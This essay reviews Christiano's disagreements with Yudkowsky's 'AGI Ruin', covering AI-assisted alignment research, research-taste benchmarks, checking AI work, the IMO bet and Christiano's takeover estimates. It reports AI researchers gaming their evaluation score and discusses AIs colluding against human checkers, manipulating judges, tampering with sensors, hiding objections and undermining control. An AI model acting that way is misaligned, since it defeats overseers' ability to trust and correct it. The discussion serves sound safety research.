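Christiano expected AI to do a growing share of alignment research. He thought AI systems would be able to help in small ways, by generating ideas, spotting problems and suggesting changes, well before they could double the pace of AI research (disagreement 7). By the time they could double it, he thought, they could also greatly speed up alignment work. He admitted that AIs may fail to solve alignment, just as people might. But if they speed up both kinds of research, self-improvement would not by itself cause alignment to fall behind.

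Christiano imagined these early systems learning small tasks with quick feedback and then combining their skills in large projects, at first alongside many people (disagreement 15). One commenter understood Yudkowsky to think that an AI trained this way would either be too weak for the large projects or have developed a general intelligence that makes it lethal.

Christiano's timing argument depends on AI speeding up alignment research about as much as it speeds up AI research. Suppose dangerous AI is eight years of ordinary research away, and AI doubles the pace so that it arrives in four. If alignment research also goes twice as fast, it still gets eight years' worth of work done. If it goes only 1.25 times as fast, it gets five years' worth done. The critical review gave a reason to expect something like the second case. Success is often easier to specify exactly in AI research than in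 alignment research, and AI learns best where success is easy to specify.

Two benchmarks from 2026 support the reviewer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. The model being tested proposed each experiment, and a second AI, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each of the eight tasks allowed 40 hours on one advanced chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task served as the standard.

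Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. It would typically need about 17 hours of computing to match what the best expert achieved in 40. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of computing used, showed no such acceleration and doubled about every 15 months. These results are good evidence for Christiano's claim that AI can contribute a lot to research before it takes over, but Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results.

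The other benchmark covers harder judgements. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. On 92 pairs, the best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Other human researchers would have agreed about 77% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Almost all the models scored close to 50%, including some of the best at general tasks.

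The benchmark is small, with a margin of about ten percentage points for each model, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. According to the forum version of *TASTE*, it is uncertain whether good judgement about verifiable research will carry over to work that is hard to verify. For now, the result favours the reviewer's worry that AI will help capabilities more than alignment.

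AI does well at alignment research when the results can be scored. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reports an experiment in which a weak AI model has to teach a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman AI. The score is 0% if the stronger model ends up no better than its teacher and 100% if it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers reached 23% after seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

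The gain vanished when the method was tried in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, so the result supports Christiano less clearly than it first appears to. Anthropic also found that the AIs doing the research had gamed the score in ways nobody had anticipated, and concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from coming up with ideas to designing evaluations.

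In a more successful follow-up, Claude independently trained models to do well on public benchmarks for common alignment failures, and its best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Even so, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

Christiano's correction to disagreement 22 fits this uneven mix of abilities. Yudkowsky expected AI minds to be utterly alien and to understand much that humans don't. Christiano thought AIs might learn much of how to think by predicting humans, and that their speed and low cost would let them transform the world while they were still worse than people in many ways. He originally added that such systems would make human work on alignment obsolete. A commenter called this "a pretty high bar", and Christiano replied, "I agree that my claim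 is incorrect." He still thought AI's contribution might be large compared with people's, but that people would have plenty to add because their strengths differ.

Christiano was less sure how human-like the training would be. Yudkowsky doubted that imitating human thought could produce a powerful AI, because most of that thought never shows up in words. Christiano gave imitation about even odds of being economically competitive (disagreement 20). The critical review pointed out that developers already add reinforcement learning to imitation, and that doing so loses whatever safety the imitation provided.

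### Checking the work

People can use an AI's alignment research only if they can tell whether it is any good. Yudkowsky argued that they can't judge anything powerful enough to matter. In his view, a useful plan would rely on facts that the AI has worked out and people don't know, so people could not predict the plan's results. If they could follow all the consequences, the AI would have to be weaker than they are in that field. Christiano replied that in almost every area of research and development, checking a solution is much easier than finding it (disagreement 19).

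The critical review agreed with Christiano about this but doubted that anyone could make the checking foolproof. Christiano hoped to split an argument into small steps and have a different person check each one, since it is harder for an AI to manipulate someone who sees only a little of the argument. This works for a formal proof, where every line follows rules that the checker already knows. But a long informal argument may introduce its own concepts. If a safety case defines "honest enough" in step 3 and relies on it in step 40, someone who sees only step 40 may not be able to tell whether that step is true.

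Christiano's own list of technical difficulties also includes hard cases for his rule. An AI might tamper with sensors in a way that people could not recognise even after studying its proposal for a very long time, and some bad actions have no consequences that people can understand until many years later. In *TASTE*, experienced researchers initially agreed with one another about research proposals only an estimated 53% of the time. Judging a proposal is harder than checking a finished result because it involves a forecast. Alignment research requires many such forecasts, so Christiano's rule is much more reassuring for mathematics and code than for alignment research.

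Developers could also use one AI to find flaws in another's work. Yudkowsky objected that sufficiently intelligent AIs would cooperate with each other against people. In his example, a designer that secretly wants staples and a checker that secretly wants paperclips agree to split the universe. Christiano answered that the better proposals for this kind of checking don't depend on what the AIs want (disagreement 24). Developers can keep training until they have an AI that raises compelling objections to the other's work, so training would select against an AI that held its objections back.

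The critical review replied that an AI might compete honestly almost every time and then let one fatal plan through. Gradient descent would correct the AI only afterwards, when it was too late. Somebody also has to decide which objections are compelling, so the method still depends on people's ability to judge arguments.

An AI could also win such a contest by manipulating the judge. Yudkowsky compared this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century, who still wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold. People understand their own minds so poorly that they might watch an AI's strategy work on them without understanding why it works.

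Christiano thought AI was likely to become superhuman at research before manipulation (disagreement 25). Developers train it mainly for research and give it research tools, and many AIs can work together on a problem, while each debater has to persuade the judge alone. He also weakly suspected that humans are easiest to beat at research, because it is so unlike anything they evolved to do. The results on experiment design fit the research half of his prediction, but they don't show that AI's skill at manipulation will lag far enough behind for people to serve safely as judges.

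### What Christiano expects from current methods

By November 2026, Christiano didn't think any single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, according to Patel's summary of their interview. He did think better graders and fixes for reward hacking, where an AI scores well without doing what its developers wanted, would help for the next few generations of models.

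This is less bleak than it sounds if there are several approaches. Christiano wrote in 2022 that hopes for alignment are "disjunctive", meaning that only one of them has to work (disagreement 21). Suppose there are three approaches, each with a 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is about 66% (1 − 0.7³) if they succeed or fail independently, but only 30% if they would all fail for the same reason. In Yudkowsky's central argument, the shared reason is that every approach researchers develop on weak systems has to carry over to strong ones.

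Patel summarizes the remaining hope as AIs working out the solution during the intelligence explosion. This is Christiano's timing argument from 2022, but with far less time for people to check the results. Christiano also told Patel that current risk assessment is probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong. The AIs would need good evaluations to work towards, and Anthropic's automated researchers still needed people to design those.

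## How sure anyone could be, and how readers judged the two lists

Christiano's most frequent complaint was that Yudkowsky was too confident. If researchers can't yet measure the danger from AI well, it is hard to see how anyone could be nearly certain of disaster. In several of the disagreements, Christiano allowed that Yudkowsky might be right and objected only to his confidence.

### Strong claims on thin arguments

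Much of Yudkowsky's case depends on guesses about how an AI will behave in situations unlike its training. Christiano thought many of these guesses were roughly right but too "sloppy" to support a conclusion several steps later (disagreement 8). For example, if an argument has five steps and each has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before, there is only a 33% chance that all five are right. He made the same criticism of Yudkowsky's reasoning about why AIs with very different goals would all seek similar things, such as power. He thought researchers could learn a lot about these questions in advance but mostly hadn't yet.

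Yudkowsky also generalised from his own failures. MIRI had failed to find a coherent formula for "corrigibility", an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Christiano thought this was weak evidence that corrigibility is unworkable, because MIRI would probably fail at the large majority of problems that established research fields routinely solve (disagreement 11). If MIRI would fail at 95% of the solvable problems of this kind, someone who put the chance that a formula exists at 50% before MIRI's search should lower it only to 49% after the search failed. Christiano concluded that people mostly don't know how hard alignment is, and that they may well fail at it even if it is easy.

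Christiano was equally unimpressed by Yudkowsky's remarks on how science works (disagreement 12), and brought up two of his old predictions. Yudkowsky had predicted that physicists would be proved wrong about the Higgs boson, which they discovered in 2012. He had also expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. The critical reviewer, who disagrees with Christiano on most technical questions, agreed with him here and called the Higgs prediction "incredibly biased".

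In disagreement 23, Christiano accused Yudkowsky of repeatedly finding something that matters in the long run and then asserting that it matters soon. For example, Yudkowsky expected AIs to read each other's code and so verify that the others would keep a bargain. Christiano thought early AIs would be far too messy for this and would have to judge each other by their behaviour, much as people do. He thought Yudkowsky's track record was impossible to assess, because the predicted effects always begin at some later point and Yudkowsky never has to count a prediction as wrong.

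Yudkowsky also wrote that other people couldn't have produced a document like *AGI Ruin*, which he took as a sign that they were unlikely to contribute much. Christiano called the document mostly rhetoric or teaching (disagreement 27). He listed ten difficulties from his own center's report on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to tell people what it knows, and considered them as severe as the twenty or so technical ones in Yudkowsky's list. About half of the ten were not in that list.

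The household robot can illustrate several of the ten. Suppose the owner trains it to answer the question "Is the room tidy?" by rewarding answers that match the owner's judgement. The robot might learn to report what it knows, or it might learn to predict what the owner would say. The answers would differ only when the robot has noticed a mess that the owner hasn't, such as one behind the sofa.

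Training may produce the second habit because owners make mistakes, as in agreement 16. Christiano gave two other reasons. Even if the owner makes no mistakes, a robot that understands the world already has a model of people and can quickly reuse it. For a robot without such a model, learning one may be simpler than translating its own alien concepts into human ones.

Rewarding fast answers may not make an AI honest, even if honesty takes less computing than imitating a person. An AI that has learnt to search for strategies may do best by settling on a slow one, because finding a fast one takes longer than running a slow one. Christiano could produce ten such problems "off the top of my head", so he was hardly an optimist about the technical work. But he didn't think that a list of unsolved problems, however long, justifies near-certainty that they will stay unsolved, especially when the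 list doesn't deal with the most serious proposals for solving them (disagreement 17).

### Intuition, argument and prediction

At the end of the post, Christiano considered whether Yudkowsky might have good intuitions that he can't fully explain. Mathematicians who have spent years proving similar theorems can have an excellent sense of whether a theorem is true, but if two of them disagree, they look for a proof. Christiano thought Yudkowsky should likewise set out his arguments in enough detail for critics to examine them. If Yudkowsky's intuitions come instead from twenty years of watching the world, he should be able to predict things better than people who don't share them. Christiano offered to make predictions on any question Yudkowsky thought relevant, and expected to do slightly better than him.

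Yudkowsky's intuitions about superintelligence have not been corrected by experience, because nobody has built one yet. This makes them harder to defend on the grounds that experts often know more than they can explain. A doctor may see that a patient is seriously ill before being able to say why, but the doctor has seen thousands of patients and learnt what happened to them. One commenter, who had debated Yudkowsky at length, thought his intuitions about the broad direction of progress were excellent but so abstract that they left out the particular routes by which a solution might arrive. The commenter also thought that if Yudkowsky understood his key ideas well enough to justify his confidence, he would have found them easier to explain.

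The critical review gave a better reply. It argued that if a rocket's designers have overlooked something important, the oversight is much more likely to make the rocket explode than to make it more efficient. It added that few possible futures are good, so whatever people don't understand about AI makes a good one less likely. This is a good answer to anyone who finds uncertainty comforting, but it doesn't justify Yudkowsky's near-certainty. Designers who don't know what they have overlooked can't be 99% sure of an explosion either, and Christiano expects a great many tests of AI before the equivalent of the launch.

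The reviewer also answered disagreement 26, where Christiano saw no reason to defer to Yudkowsky about what a successful plan looks like. The reviewer didn't ask anyone to defer, but thought Christiano's post failed to convey how reckless the present course is. They imagined a company that plans to set off a supernova near the solar system and promises to steer the blast away from Earth, using a theory that nobody understands. The arguments that the steering will fail may be speculative, but the reviewer thought a sane civilisation would still make the company wait. Someone can accept this argument for stopping without being confident of doom, and Christiano has since adopted a similar view.

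### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky had already looked for questions on which their predictions would differ, and had found one clear disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad. In this yearly contest, high-school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth 42 points in total. Christiano competed in 2008.

Christiano wrote down the terms of the bet in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance at less than 8% that an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would win a gold medal, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, normally the sixth.

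He later posted detailed rules for conceding under *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the prediction market Manifold. The AI had to exist before 15 July 2025 and solve enough problems without partial credit. Its developer could grade the proofs as long as the grades looked defensible, but couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best one.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that AIs from OpenAI and Google each scored 35 points in July 2025, exactly the threshold for gold. The contest's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's entry (Google DeepMind, 2025). Both AIs solved the first five problems but not the sixth, so Christiano lost on the medal, but that year's results don't count against his 4%. A commenter under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reports that the market resolved to "yes" and that Christiano confirmed the result.

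Christiano had said in advance how much a loss should count against him. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who trusted the two men equally beforehand should trust Yudkowsky twice as much afterwards, which is one "bit" of evidence. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, or about an eighth of a bit. At one bit per win, Yudkowsky would need ten wins in a row to be ahead by about a thousand to one. A commenter thought that even doubling was far too much, given how little time either man had spent on the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

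The bet was also a poor test of their disagreement. Yudkowsky, at 16%, didn't expect a gold medal either. Another commenter believed that most people in deep learning would have given a higher probability than he did, and Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy about the bet. Christiano's theory of smooth progress applies to crowded fields with a lot of investment, and automated theorem proving had had little. The two had looked for an event that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could take a risk too, but they found none that was clearly defined and would resolve in time. Yudkowsky replied that he had named several outcomes that fit Christiano's view better than his own, including the world economy doubling over four years before the world ends.

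Still, Christiano was wrong about how AI would win gold as well as about the odds. He had thought the most likely winner was a fairly traditional theorem prover in an easy year, when 28 points or fewer would be enough for gold. The winners were general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, and they needed 35 points. Even before the 2025 contest, he wrote that public progress in mathematics was near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He also suspected that, like many people, he overrated how hard the tasks in his own field were.

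An OpenAI researcher described the company's result as the work of a small team pursuing an idea few people believed in. Yudkowsky could count this as evidence for his old prediction about small groups, though the team worked inside one of the largest AI companies.

Christiano had said that a gold medal should also raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. It would also suggest that he was generally too sure of his forecasts, which is the fault he found in Yudkowsky.

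### What readers made of the two lists

Several alignment researchers wrote under the post that they agreed with most of it, and one objected to only a handful of the 46 points. Another reader had skimmed *AGI Ruin* but read Christiano's reply in one sitting. The person who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum liked it more than anything else on the subject. They said it "lacks the rhetorical oomph" of Yudkowsky's list, and were a little sad that the piece getting the most attention seemed to be the less accurate one.

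One commenter, a graduate student in mathematics who was moving into alignment, had privately written a list of disagreements with Yudkowsky and found that much of it matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky replied, "Why privately?!" He wondered whether people were afraid to disagree in public until Christiano had done so, and urged anyone who thought they had a solution to speak up.

The student replied with reasons for hesitating, in order of importance. Writing the list up properly would take a lot of work, a newcomer's objections might look like the ramblings of someone who didn't understand the field, and somebody better known would probably publish a better reply. The student had also been angry about *AGI Ruin* and worried that the anger would show. The last reason, which accounted for perhaps 1% of the hesitation, was a plan to invite Yudkowsky to give a guest lecture at Harvard.

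Other readers blamed Yudkowsky's tone. One argued that people stop proposing things when a community's most respected member writes a long, angry post about how useless everyone else's efforts are. Another said that LessWrong had become noticeably more hostile in the previous few months. Yudkowsky suspected that people were anticipating pushback from others as well as from him. Some readers defended him. One trusted his judgement more because he so obviously wasn't trying to impress anyone, and another recommended ignoring what he thinks of people and checking whether his claims are true.

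If newcomers who disagreed kept quiet, the reaction to *AGI Ruin* in its first two weeks made Yudkowsky's views look more widely shared than they were. But the student's first reason was the effort involved, so fear explains only part of the silence.

LessWrong's readers later voted on the lasting value of posts from 2022. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, 168 of that year's 5,330 posts reached the final vote. *AGI Ruin* came first, MIRI's "Death With Dignity" post second and Christiano's reply third. A post giving the DeepMind alignment team's opinions on the arguments in *AGI Ruin* came 116th. Voters scored posts as good, important or extremely important, so the ranking shows that they valued both sides of the argument, but not which side they believed.

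One person who reviewed the post for the vote thought that, where the two lists conflict, most people working on the problem had held views closer to Christiano's, and mostly still did. The reviewer still cited the post to people who had got the idea from social media that a single "safety" camp faced a camp of "optimists". This is one person's impression, and nobody had counted how many people held each view, but it fits the comments.

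The critical review, written for the same vote, divided the field into "Prosers", who want to experiment on the kind of AI that companies already build to learn how to align it, and "Poets", who want to solve more of the problem in theory first. The reviewer identified as a Poet and thought Prosers were often overconfident too, though Christiano less so than most.

Yudkowsky rejected the label for himself. He didn't expect solutions on paper to work either, and he advised humanity to "back off and augment", meaning to stop and become more intelligent before trying again. When the reviewer asked how augmented people would solve the problem, he said they could do it however they liked, once they had stopped expecting things to work that sometimes don't. One reader found this coy, but it does show that Yudkowsky worries about people who are too sure their solution will work, whereas Christiano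 worries about a critic who is too sure that none will.

### Christiano's own numbers

Christiano has put numbers on his beliefs several times, and they are easy to confuse.

| Date | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | People lose control to AI, with no deadline | about 20% |
| 2022 | Singularity by 2030 | about 15% |
| 2022 | Singularity by 2040 | about 40% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | 4% |
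| September 2026 | The same within three years | 15% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover within one year | nearer 10% than 1% |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence within one year, if developers don't slow down | about 33% |

The "singularity" rows are about when AI makes change explosively fast, whether that goes well or badly. One reader couldn't reconcile a 40% chance of this by 2040 with agreement 8, in which Christiano expected the transformation to take years rather than decades. He explained that agreement 8 counts the years only from when AI has a large effect, such as raising GDP by 10%, and that AI in 2022 was far from that point.

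Christiano's 20% covers the whole transition to advanced AI, however long it takes, while his 2026 estimates of loss of control cover only the next year or three, so the lower figure of 4% doesn't mean the danger has fallen. If his overall figure were still 20%, three quarters of the danger would fall within three years of September 2026, but the overall figure has more probably risen. Under his two September estimates, the danger also grows from 4% in the first year to an average of about 6% in each of the next two.

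The last row of the table covers the arrival of superintelligence if developers don't slow down. Christiano described his September figures as "all-things-considered", so they include the possibility of a slowdown. If the 10% figure also includes it, and if only a superintelligence could take over that soon, then he gives takeover at least a 30% chance once superintelligence exists. Both assumptions could be wrong. He also cautioned that his numbers express a subjective sense of how big the problem is and don't come from a model that gives precise or stable estimates. That caution seems warranted, since the one-year figure roughly doubled in two months.

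In 2022 a commenter described their own position as roughly what Christiano would think if he expected AI much sooner. Christiano asked whether shorter timelines should change any of his disagreements. The commenter thought most would not change, but that if Christiano came to believe there was a 50% chance of a singularity by 2030, he would expect a faster takeoff, less competent governments, less effective policy work, less progress on alignment, fewer useful warnings and a significantly higher chance of doom.

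The commenter also described the future they thought Christiano had in mind. In 2035 people would still control huge bureaucracies of cheap, clever AIs that lacked some key skill. Minor disasters would have served as warnings, alignment research would have had another thirteen years, and the singularity would still be at least five years away. The commenter thought that world had a better than even chance of turning out all right, but didn't expect to live in it.

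Someone who gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance within a single year probably now gives it more than 50% by 2030, unless they expect a long pause. So the commenter's condition has roughly been met, and some of the predicted changes have followed. Christiano now expects a much faster takeoff than he did before, and he expects serious danger much sooner.

On policy, by contrast, he now relies more on coordination between companies and governments than he did in 2022. In September he wrote that recent public incidents suggest AIs trained to get as much reward as they can may undermine human control and hide the evidence. Whether these warnings are useful depends on what developers do about them, and he didn't think the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.
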